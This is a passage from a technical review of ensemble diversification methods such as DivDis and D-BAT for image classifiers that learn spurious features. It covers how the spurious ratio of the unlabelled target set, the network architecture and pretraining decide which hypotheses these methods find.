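Suppose each head labels half of the target images "camel". If the heads agree on all the images, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they agree on three quarters, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they agree on half, it is 0. As agreement falls below half, the mutual information rises again, reaching 1 bit when the heads disagree on every image, because reversing one head's prediction then gives the other's.

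Lee and colleagues chose this property over simply rewarding different predictions. They point out that any classifier has an "adversary" that gives the opposite answer on every target image while relying on the same features. For example, swapping the labels of a background detector reverses its predictions, but it still relies on the background.

The label-balance term rules out a head that labels every target image "cow", which would also have zero mutual information with any other head:

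$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = \sum_{a} p_i(a) \log \frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the expected share of target images with label $a$. Taking it from the source data assumes that camels are about as common in the target set as in the source data. Lee and colleagues report that DivDis isn't very sensitive to this setting.

D-BAT scores one image at a time. If $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to label $y$, the penalty for an image is

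$$\mathcal{A} = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

The quantity in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities. If both give "camel" a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71, using natural logarithms. If one gives "camel" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. As both models become certain of the same label, the penalty grows without limit. With more than two labels, D-BAT takes one model's top label and groups the rest together, so it compares only the probabilities the two models give to that top label.

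The two formulas rest on different assumptions about the rule that someone hopes to find. If ordinary training has learned the background rule, D-BAT favours a second rule that contradicts it on every target image. DivDis favours a second rule that is independent of the background rule, which means agreeing with it on exactly half of the images when there are equal numbers of cows and camels. If instead a fifth of the target images show camels and a fifth show sand, independent rules agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them.

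Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a new feature in a simplified case. Each image has a colour and a shape, both coded as 0 or 1, and the two values always match in the source data. The first model relies on colour. If the target set contains only images in which colour and shape conflict, the second model has to rely on shape. They note that the proof depends on the target set containing such images.

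They also give a general reason for seeking opposition. Write $h^*$ for the true rule, $h_1$ for the first model, $\mathcal{H}^*$ for all the rules that fit the source data best, and $L_T$ for how much two rules differ on the target set. Since $h^*$ is one of the rules in $\mathcal{H}^*$,

$$L_T(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*} L_T(h_1, h)$$

The first model's error on the target set therefore can't exceed its disagreement with the most contrary rule that fits the source data, and D-BAT tries to find that rule. This is a good argument for using D-BAT to estimate how wrong the first model might be, but it's no reason to expect the most contrary rule to be the true one.

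Pagliardini and colleagues go further and call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure". They disagree with Lee and colleagues, who wrote the DivDis paper, largely because the two groups used different target points. Pagliardini and colleagues adapted a toy problem from that paper and drew target points only from the areas where the first rule and the true rule conflict. The two rules therefore have the highest possible mutual information, and minimising it leads to a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues also drew points from the areas where the rules agree, which makes the rules independent, so minimising mutual information gives the right answer.

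### One square, two answers

Benoit and colleagues made this dependence precise using what they call the spurious ratio, the share $r$ of a dataset on which the spurious rule and the true rule give the same answer. In source data where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, $r = 1$. In a target set where every animal stands on the wrong background, $r = 0$. If half the cows and half the camels stand on the wrong background, $r = 0.5$.

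They worked out what each measure does on a square, which we can describe using cows and camels. The horizontal coordinate $x_1$ measures the animal's hump and the vertical coordinate $x_2$ measures the greenness of the background, both from −1 to 1. The source data fill the top left quarter (cows on grass) and the bottom right quarter (camels on sand). Every rule must be a straight line through the centre. The animal rule is the vertical line, with camels to its right, and the background rule is the horizontal line, with camels below it. Every upward-sloping line between them also fits the source data perfectly.

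Benoit and colleagues assume that the first hypothesis is the background rule, which ordinary training might produce, and then look for the second. To compare the measures fairly, they use a sequential version of DivDis that trains one hypothesis after another, as D-BAT does.

The target set contains the two quarters of the square where animal and background conflict, plus a strip of each quarter where they match. In the upper half, the set runs from $x_1 = -r/(1-r)$ to $x_1 = 1$, and the lower half is the same shape rotated by 180 degrees. A fraction $r$ of the target set therefore lies where the two rules agree.

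We can find the second hypothesis of sequential DivDis by comparing areas in the upper half, where the target set has an area of $1/(1-r)$. The background rule labels all of it "cow". A line at an angle $\beta$ from the horizontal labels everything to its left "cow", which covers the strip of matched photographs, with an area of $r/(1-r)$, and a triangle with an area of $\tfrac{1}{2}\cot\beta$. Sequential DivDis needs the two rules to agree on half of the target set, so

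$$\frac{r}{1-r} + \frac{\cot\beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2(1-r)}$$

which gives

$$\beta = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right)$$

The line mislabels that triangle and a matching one in the lower half. Their combined area is $\cot\beta$ and the square's area is 4, so the line's accuracy over the whole square is $1 - \frac{1-2r}{4(1-r)}$.

At r = 0, D-BAT's target set contains only conflicting photographs. The animal rule and the background rule with its labels swapped both contradict the background rule on all of them, but only the animal rule also fits the source data, so D-BAT finds it. When r is above 0, the target set includes cows on grass, and D-BAT penalises the second hypothesis for also labelling them cows. If both hypotheses are completely certain of their answers, the penalty for a single agreement is infinite. D-BAT then selects the swapped background rule, even though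 it gets every source photograph wrong.

| Spurious ratio of target set | Sequential DivDis: angle | Sequential DivDis: accuracy | D-BAT: second hypothesis | D-BAT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 75% | Animal rule | 100% |
| 0.25 | 56.3° | 83.3% | Swapped background rule | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100% | Swapped background rule | 50% |

All the accuracies are for the whole square, where the four combinations of animal and background are equally common. The line at 45° mixes the two features, labelling an animal a camel when its hump value exceeds the greenness of its background. The D-BAT result at 0.25 depends on the classifiers being completely certain. When Benoit and colleagues trained real linear classifiers, which are never completely certain, D-BAT's line rotated gradually from the animal rule towards the swapped background rule as r increased.

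The proof by Benoit and colleagues covers only straight lines and sequential training. Experiments with a small neural network on the same square showed the same pattern. Ordinary DivDis, which trains its heads together rather than sequentially, also recovered the true rule when r was 0.5 and missed it when r was 0.

### From the square to photographs

This changes the interpretation of the Waterbirds-CC result, because its target set was evenly mixed, with a spurious ratio of 0.5, the value at which DivDis works best on the square.

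Benoit and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for images by varying the target set and keeping the source data fixed. They used the stacked digits and photographs, with zeros paired with cars and ones with trucks in the source data. They could set r to any value by choosing how often the target set followed this pairing. They trained LeNet, a small image network, and tested the better hypothesis on images where digit and photograph were unrelated.

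D-BAT did best at r = 0, and both versions of DivDis did best at r = 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points. Stacking digits on images of clothing gave a similar pattern. As r approached 1, all the methods fell to chance. No measure based on predictions for the target images could prevent that, because it can't distinguish two rules that agree on all of them.

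Tuning the diversity term's weight didn't solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each spurious ratio, using held-out balanced images, but D-BAT and DivDis still performed best at different ratios.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, a version of the celebrity photographs in which gender perfectly predicts the label, hair colour, in the source data. The table gives average test accuracy.

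| Method on CelebA-CC | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at its predicted ratio, but moving the ratio between 0 and 0.5 changed D-BAT's accuracy by only 1.8 points and sequential DivDis's by 1.3. At r = 0, which should favour D-BAT, the two were nearly tied. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 1 lowered their accuracy by 8.2 and 12.9 points, respectively. On these photographs, having some target images that broke the pattern mattered much more than matching the measure to their exact proportion. Average accuracy may also hide a larger difference within a small group, such as men with an uncommon hair colour. The 30-point drops therefore show that the choice of measure can matter a great deal, but they don't show that it usually does.

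Target sets from ordinary use may well have a ratio above 0.5, since whatever created the pattern in the source data probably still operates to some degree. If a target set had 100 unlabelled photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and only 10 animals stood on the wrong background, the animal rule and the background rule would disagree on 10 photographs. But 50 disagreements would best satisfy DivDis's measure, and 100 would best satisfy D-BAT's. A second hypothesis that fully satisfied either measure would have to mislabel at least 40 photographs.

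One remedy is to give the diversity term a smaller weight. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from 1 down to one millionth, and preferred smaller ones when the target images resembled the source images. They explain that strong pressure to disagree can force the second model into errors when the first is already right. Choosing a small weight therefore partly reflects a belief that the first model is right about most of the target set.

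Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting target images with a particular spurious ratio, or combining the two measures according to an estimate of the ratio. A few labels are enough for a rough estimate. If an ordinarily trained model has learned the spurious rule, the share of target images it labels correctly is the spurious ratio. With a true ratio of 0.5, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points for 16 labels and 5 for 100. The labeled images have to be a random sample, not the high-disagreement images that DivDis normally selects.

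The estimate is harder to interpret when the ratio is high. If the first model classifies 90% of the target images correctly, it may have learned the spurious rule, with most of the target set still following the old pattern. Or it may have learned the true rule imperfectly. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone, and the two cases require different responses.

### The target set as part of the measure

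The best formula depends on the target images, so it makes more sense to treat the formula and the images together as the measure of difference. In DivDis, two functions that agree on every target image count as the same hypothesis, and the method looks only for functions that disagree on at least one. Lee and colleagues describe the target set as specifying the directions of variation that are "most important to us".

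D-BAT's measure gets around Watanabe's theorem by counting only some properties of a rule. With a target set of 100 photographs, it gives equal weight to 100 properties, each of the form "labels this photograph a camel", and no weight to any others. If 90 of the photographs were taken at night, two rules that differ only on daytime photographs can differ on at most 10% of the set. Adding a second copy of a photograph doubles the weight of its property. Someone who gathers target images for convenience therefore sets these weights without intending to.

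The target images don't have to resemble the test images. Pagliardini and colleagues ran D-BAT with two kinds of target set, one from the same distribution as the test images and one from a different one.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target images like the test images | D-BAT, other target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
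| Tumour images from hospitals (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the stacked digits and photographs, the other target images paired zeros and ones with subjects such as frogs and cats. The task is to tell cars from trucks, so a frog has no correct label. The frogs still helped a little, because a second model that relies only on the digit in the same way as a digit detector can't disagree with it on them. The target set provides no evidence about the true rule's answers. It only causes training to count differences unrelated to the digit. Accuracy was 15 points lower than with cars and trucks, so the choice of images had a large effect. For the tumour images, the other target set came from a different hospital and kept about two thirds of the gain.

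A badly chosen target set can also let the second model disagree with the first without learning another useful feature. Suppose that all the source photographs come from one camera and all the target photographs from another, and that the images reveal which camera took them. The second model can then learn to use the background for source photographs and reverse its answer for target photographs. It would fit the source data and disagree with the first model on every target photograph without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling source images from target images is easier than learning another useful feature. They found that large networks can more easily exploit such shortcuts. Benoit and colleagues report that the best network depends on the target set.

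DivDis has a similar weakness. Suppose one rule classifies photographs by their background, and a second rule does the same but reverses its answer on half of the target photographs, chosen by an irrelevant detail such as brightness. The two rules can be statistically independent. Neither formula requires the difference between two hypotheses to be meaningful, so both rely on training to find a meaningful difference more easily than a contrived one.

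### Synthetic target sets

If suitable target images are hard to collect, a researcher could try to generate them. Pagliardini and colleagues did this for a toy problem with points on a plane, moving each source point slightly in whichever direction made the two models disagree most. They found that this doesn't work for deep networks on images. Such networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that some change will usually make them disagree, and finding it doesn't necessarily push them towards different features.

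DiffDiv, the method in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), generates whole images instead. It first trains a diffusion model on the source dataset. This model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. DiffDiv then trains several classifiers to fit the real, labelled images and to disagree on the synthetic ones. The researchers used 3,000 synthetic images in every experiment and found that changing this number made a negligible difference.

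An earlier paper on the idea, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), reports diversity comparable to that of methods that rely on additional data. The tests used a benchmark in which, as in the collages, every feature predicts the label perfectly in the training images.

The synthetic images come from a diffusion model that has seen only the source data. If that model reproduced the source distribution exactly, it would generate only cows on grass and camels on sand. The spurious ratio would be 1, and pushing the classifiers to disagree would achieve nothing useful. DiffDiv therefore needs a diffusion model that departs from its training data by recombining features that always appeared together. Whether the model generates a cow on sand, rather than a blurred cow on grass, depends on its inductive bias and on how long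 it trains. DiffDiv compared models trained for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data, using that number as a rough measure of how faithful each model was to the source data.

The method removes the need to collect extra photographs, but the preference that used to come from choosing those photographs now comes partly from the generator. The earlier paper presents it as an advantage that nobody has to control how diverse the synthetic images are. Leaving the spurious ratio to the generator is risky, because the results on stacked images depended strongly on that ratio. But someone could check it by counting how many of the cows are standing on sand in a sample of the 3,000 images.

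## Which hypotheses can a given network find?

Neither diversity formula favours a meaningful difference over a contrived one, so the network largely determines which kind training produces. Its architecture limits which rules it can represent, and training reaches some of those rules far more easily than others. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) calls such a limit a hard bias, and a tendency towards some of the rules the network can represent a soft bias.

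### Rules that a network cannot represent

The eight rules from the table of photographs show what a hard bias does. A linear classifier adds up one weight for a hump, one for sand and one for night, and answers "camel" when the total exceeds a threshold. It can represent seven of the eight rules, including the odd-looking rule 5, which it represents with weights of 1, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5.

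It can't represent rule 7. Under that rule, the answer is "camel" for a humped animal on grass by day and a humpless animal on sand at night, but "cow" for a humped animal on grass at night and a humpless animal on sand by day. Each pair of photographs contains one hump, one sandy background and one night, so the two pairs have the same combined total whatever the weights. But the camels' total must exceed twice the threshold and the cows' total must not, so no weights can produce this rule.

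A linear classifier could not learn rule 7 even if the diversity measure favoured it. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on a toy problem with points on a plane, and together the heads spanned all the straight boundaries that fit the source data. This coverage was good, but the experimenters had already limited the possible boundaries to straight lines by using linear heads.

A network with one hidden layer can represent all eight rules, and a large network can represent practically any labelling. For large networks, the range of possible hypotheses narrows mostly during training.

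### Rules that training seldom reaches

Parity rules are an extreme case of rules that small networks can represent but have great trouble learning. A parity rule's output depends on whether an odd number of k particular yes-or-no features are present. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a comparison of two common architectures on parity problems, cites a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that training networks with one hidden layer fails on fixed parities, with a difficulty that grows exponentially in k. Fewer than k of the features give no information about the output, so training has no partial success to build on.

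Networks also ignore features that are much easier to learn than parities. Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the complex features in their synthetic data when the simple feature was present, but learned them to 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when it was absent.

They also proved, for a small case, that training settles on the simple feature. Each example has d coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. Either of these coordinates is enough to identify the class, and the rest are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights of a network with one hidden layer are roughly √d times as large on the first coordinate as on the second. The weights on the second have barely moved from their random starting values.

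The start of training suggests why. If we code the two classes as 1 and −1, the first change to a weight is roughly proportional to the product of its coordinate and the class, averaged over the examples. This average is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, where the 1s and −1s cancel out. Training therefore increases the weight on the first coordinate. Once that coordinate separates all the examples by a wide enough margin, the loss is zero, so training doesn't change the other weight.

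With a diversity term, training continues after the source loss has vanished, because the term stays positive as long as the hypotheses agree on too many target images. But the term acts on the same kind of network, usually with the same kind of starting weights, so the second hypothesis will probably be whichever disagreeing rule is next easiest to reach.

More source data can help in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning with sending someone the labels in as few bits as possible, by first describing a rule $h$ and then correcting its mistakes on the data $D$:

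$$\text{total length} = L(h) + L(D \mid h)$$

A compression-based theory predicts that a learner switches from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once it has enough data that the feature shortens the list of corrections by more than it lengthens the rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 400, and that 5% of the photographs break the pattern, as in the original Waterbirds training set. Correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so after about 1,050 photographs the animal rule has a shorter total description than the background rule plus its corrections. In Waterbirds-CC no photographs break the pattern, so the background rule needs no corrections and its description remains shorter however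 many photographs there are.

### Where the preference for simple rules comes from

Much of a network's preference for simple rules exists before training starts, though researchers have often attributed it to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights. Setting the weights at random picks a rule at random, but some rules are more likely than others. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), common architectures and ways of choosing the starting weights concentrate the probability sharply on simple rules. This distribution is a prior in the strict sense, because the network has not yet received any data.

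In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a network's bias toward simple functions comes from its activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers replaced it with an adjustable curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines, and searched for the shape that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. Across more than 20 datasets, the best shape depended on the problem. For classifying standard image collections, a search that began from ReLU ended with a curve very similar to those already in common use. For data tables and for predicting numbers, other curves did better because they made complex functions easier to learn.

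They also found that different curves led networks to learn different features from images that offered a shortcut. Which feature is simplest therefore depends partly on the network, and changing one component can alter which hypothesis it finds first. The search still leaves a preference, because it fits the curve to held-out data, and whoever chooses those data decides which features the curve will favour.

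A similar study of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, suggests that a bias that suits one problem often suits another poorly (*Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tuned the architecture separately for eight small tasks, such as adding numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. On some tasks, the standard transformer's results varied widely with the random seed, which the researchers read as a sign of underspecification. Tuning removed that variation, but the tuned architectures rarely helped on other tasks unless they were closely related, and many did worse than the standard design. For ordinary language and computer code, the gains were smaller but carried over much better.

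### Heads on a shared network

DivDis narrows the choice further because its heads share a network. Benoit and colleagues describe them as linear classifiers on top of a common feature extractor. With two labels, we can write the score of head $i$ for an image $x$ as

$$s_i(x) = w_i \cdot \varphi(x) + b_i$$

where φ turns the image into a list of numbers, and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ belong to that head alone. If φ gives the same numbers for two images, every head gives them the same label. If φ records how green the background is and nothing else, then every head is a background detector of some kind. And if φ returns just the hump, the sand and the night, no head can represent rule 7, no matter how many heads there are.

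DivDis trains φ along with the heads, so the diversity term can in principle bring back a feature that φ has dropped, if enough of the feature is left to recover. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) measured how much is left, using stacked digits and photographs, by testing how well a simple classifier could read the photograph's class from a network's middle layers. He trained networks in successive rounds, with a procedure meant to make later networks learn features that earlier ones had missed. The classifier did substantially worse on the early networks than on the later ones. Ordinary training therefore seems to lose some information about the photograph well before the final layer, where a new head would have to find it.

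Without a diversity term, members of a shared network tend to become near-copies of each other. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines a kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Four members trained on handwritten digits disagreed on almost none of the test images, even images unlike the training data, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes the same risk for heads on a frozen network, which can learn similar decision rules despite having different weights.

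DivDis and the spiking-ensemble work counter this by training the heads to disagree. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) instead adds the output of a second, frozen network with random weights to each head's output. Each head then has to learn a different correction to reach the right labels, which keeps the heads from becoming alike. These differences come from random weights, so there is no particular reason for them to correspond to the difference between an animal and its background.

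Training models to disagree does not always help either. Yunis found a diversity penalty that beat ordinary ensembles on images, by a wide margin when he tested the learned features on new kinds of data. He then tried that penalty and several others on language models, but none beat an ensemble of independently trained models.

D-BAT avoids the shared bottleneck by training separate networks, which takes more computation. But those networks still usually have the same architecture and pretraining.

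### Ten networks on two datasets

Pretraining means training a network on another dataset first and starting from the resulting weights. DivDis and D-BAT used a ResNet50 pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. To test how much this choice matters, Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, using two hypotheses and three random seeds each time. Two of the ten started from random weights, and the other eight were pretrained on ImageNet-1k in different ways.

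Benoit and colleagues used two datasets, Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. Office-Home has 65 categories of everyday objects in several visual styles. The networks trained on its product pictures and clip art and were tested on its ordinary photographs. To keep the labelling step from affecting the comparison, they assumed that a perfect selector picks the better DivDis head. The D-BAT figures are for the second network. The table shows seven of the ten combinations, with average accuracy for Office-Home and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC. ViT is a vision transformer, and MoCo-v2, MAE and Dino are methods of pretraining without labels.

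| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT, none | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, Dino | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
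| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

For each method and dataset, the best network beat the second best by between 10.5 and 21.1 points, and training more hypotheses did not close the gap. The ResNet50 pretrained with labels was best on Waterbirds-CC, while the ViT pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a network. The MAE network did best on ImageNet but never came first in the table, and Dino, third on ImageNet, failed with DivDis on both datasets.

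The DivDis score of 70.5% is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported with the same kind of network. Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis without its usual random image alterations and used a different copy of the dataset.

Architecture and pretraining both affected DivDis's score on Waterbirds-CC. Among the networks pretrained with labels, replacing the ResNet50 with a ViT lowered the score by 47.8 points. With a ResNet50, the score ranged from 20.4% to 70.5% depending on the pretraining. Two of the pretraining methods that use no labels, SwAV and SimCLRv2, did slightly worse than random starting weights.

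How much diversification adds seems to depend heavily on the dataset. On Office-Home, D-BAT's accuracy was within 6.1 points of ordinary training's with all ten networks, and DivDis did worse than ordinary training with seven of them. Accuracy there depended almost entirely on the choice of network. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second network beat the ordinarily trained one in nine of ten cases, often by a lot.

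### How natural are the rules that training finds?

To find out whether training produces contrived hypotheses, Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score. Take a rule $h$, label a set of images with it, and train two networks on those labels from different random starting weights. The agreement score is the share of new images on which the two networks give the same answer:

$$\text{AS}(h) = \Pr\big[h_1(x) = h_2(x)\big]$$

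Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the rules that the two networks learned. A high score means that networks of this kind reach the same answers each time they are trained on examples of the rule, so the rule suits their inductive bias. A background rule could also score very well, so a high score doesn't mean that the rule is the one we want.

The main test split the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and used group membership as the true label. It used source images on which an unrelated rule, also easy for networks to learn, gave the same answers as the true label, and target images on which the two were independent. The network was a ResNet18 without pretraining.

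| Hypothesis on CIFAR-10 | Agreement score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.83 | 100% |
| Correct on source images, random elsewhere | 0.63 | 50% |
| Found by D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% |
| Found by DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% |

The hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis found were therefore about as natural for the network as the true rule, but only a little more accurate than guessing. With two other architectures, the hypotheses they found had higher agreement scores than the true rule and accuracies between 56.1% and 59.2%. The two rules are independent on the target set, which partly explains D-BAT's low accuracy because D-BAT does badly in that case. It doesn't explain the low accuracy of DivDis, because independence is the ideal case for that method.

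This partly settles a worry about contrived rules. Training steers the methods away from arbitrary labellings, such as flipping the answer on a random half of the target images. But many regular rules also fit the source data and disagree with the spurious one, and most of them have little to do with what a person wants, so regularity alone doesn't identify the intended rule.

### How much of the preference lies in pretraining

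The results on Waterbirds depended on pretraining. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with a ResNet50, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet labels.

| Hypothesis on Waterbirds | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

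For each method, the two runs used the same architecture, diversity measure and images, but different starting weights. Changing the weights was enough to replace a rule that fails most of the time on some group of birds with one that mostly works. So in this experiment, much of the inductive bias was in the pretrained weights.

The agreement scores barely changed, but they reveal less about pretraining than they seem to, because Benoit and colleagues always measured them by training new networks from random weights. The scores therefore show that an untrained ResNet50 could learn either kind of rule consistently, but not how easily a pretrained network reaches one rather than the other.

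Pretrained weights carry evidence as well as an assumption. ImageNet's labels mostly name objects, including dozens of kinds of bird, so training on them favours features that tell birds apart. DivDis's 16 selection labels are therefore in addition to more than a million labels used in pretraining. Those earlier labels were made for a different task, and using them here assumes that the wanted rule depends on the same sort of features. That is reasonable for sorting birds, but the same features might well be a handicap for sorting photographs by habitat.

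None of this makes the diversity term superfluous. The ten-network comparison includes all four combinations for a ResNet50 on Waterbirds-CC:

| ResNet50 on Waterbirds-CC | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |

Pretraining alone added 21.5 points and DivDis alone added 16.4, but together they added 61.9. D-BAT alone added 6.4 points, and D-BAT and pretraining together added 59.1. A plausible explanation is that pretraining made the features of the birds available to the network, ordinary training still relied heavily on the background, and the pressure to disagree made one hypothesis use the birds. The results for vision transformers pretrained without labels also fit this explanation. With ordinary training, the MAE network scored 11.9%, close to what a pure background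 detector would score. D-BAT's second network, with the same architecture and pretraining, scored 55.5%.

A defender of diversification can fairly cite these figures. For a given network, the method often finds a good rule that ordinary training misses, and D-BAT's gain can't come from picking the better of two networks, since the figures are always for its second one. But the gain depends on the second network having trained on the target images, which the ordinary one never saw. Diversification also doesn't reliably help, since the ViT pretrained with labels did worse with DivDis than with ordinary training on both datasets.

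### Different networks for different hypotheses

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining method, so that the result depends less on any bias that comes from a single choice of network.

There is some reason to expect a mixture of architectures to produce more varied hypotheses. Changing the activation function alone changed which image features a network learned, and Benoit and colleagues constructed data on which two architectures learn different spurious rules. But the four networks that all relied on the digit in Shah and colleagues' stacked images had quite different designs; they included ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Shah and colleagues also found that small changes to an input that fooled one type of network often fooled other types, which they attribute to the same features being simple for different networks. Where one feature is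 much simpler than the rest, a mixture of architectures may produce the same hypothesis several times.

*OPERA* (2026), a system for analysing biomedical images, combines three architectures, a ViT, a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121, on the grounds that their different inductive biases make their errors less alike. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but voting gains nothing if they always make the same errors. *OPERA* acknowledges that real models' errors are often not independent, because the models may share training data and biases.

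That goal also differs from diversification's, because a vote needs most of the models to be right and diversification needs only one. *OPERA* doesn't train its models to disagree, so its results don't show whether mixing architectures makes a single good hypothesis more likely to turn up. A direct test would run DivDis or D-BAT on a mixed set of networks, then on several copies of each network in that set, with the same target images and number of hypotheses each time.

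A cruder version of the idea is to run the whole method once per network and use target labels to choose among all the results, so nobody needs to know in advance which network suits which dataset. With the two networks pretrained on labels, DivDis with perfect selection would get 70.5% on Waterbirds-CC and 70.7% on Office-Home, although neither network does well on both datasets.

Someone still has to choose the networks, and the obvious candidates may be more alike than they seem. All eight pretrained networks in the comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. A mixture drawn from them would vary in architecture and pretraining method, but every member could lack a feature that is useless for those photographs.

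## How many hypotheses are enough?

Whoever chooses the networks also has to decide how many hypotheses to train. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments, and Pagliardini and colleagues trained only one extra model when a task had two labels. A method that trains K hypotheses and keeps one can succeed only if at least one of the K is the true rule or close to it. The diversity measure also pushes the hypotheses apart, so fixing K amounts to assuming that the true rule lies near one of K rules that differ a lot.

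The cow and camel photographs have two features, the animal and the background, but more than two rules can fit their labels. If the features always match in the source data, the labels cover only two of the four combinations. Cows on sand and camels on grass have no labels, so four rules fit: follow the animal, follow the background, answer "camel" only if both features suggest a camel, or answer "camel" if either does. With four features that always match, the labels cover two of 16 combinations, and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit.

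Training one hypothesis per feature therefore assumes that the true rule follows a single feature. This assumption is sensible for sorting animals but harder to defend for diagnosing disease, where doctors often combine several signs.

### Counting the alternatives

With q classes and n unlabelled examples, there are qⁿ possible labellings. Benoit and colleagues point out that a network able to express all of them may need exponentially many hypotheses to get close to the true labelling. For 100 photographs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings with two classes, and about 10¹⁸¹ with the 65 classes of Office-Home.

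Getting close to the true labelling takes fewer hypotheses than matching it exactly, but it still takes a huge number. Suppose we want to guarantee that at least one hypothesis labels 90 or more of 100 photographs correctly, whatever the true labelling is. Each hypothesis then covers every labelling that differs from it on at most 10 photographs.

We can bound how many labellings that is by imagining that someone flips each of the hypothesis's answers with probability 0.1. A particular labelling that differs on d photographs comes up with probability $0.1^d \times 0.9^{100-d}$, which is at least $0.1^{10} \times 0.9^{90}$ when d is 10 or less. The probabilities of all these labellings add up to at most 1, so their number is at most

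$$\frac{1}{0.1^{10} \times 0.9^{90}} = 2^{100\,H(0.1)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function H is called the binary entropy, and H(0.1) is about 0.469. Each hypothesis covers at most 2⁴⁶·⁹ labellings, and together the hypotheses have to cover all 2¹⁰⁰, so

$$K \ge 2^{100(1-H(0.1))} \approx 2^{53.1} \approx 10^{16}$$

Allowing 20% error lowers this minimum to about 230 million, and allowing 30% lowers it to about 3,700. At 50%, two hypotheses are enough, because either a rule or its exact opposite must be right on at least half of the photographs. Without further assumptions, then, two hypotheses can guarantee only 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

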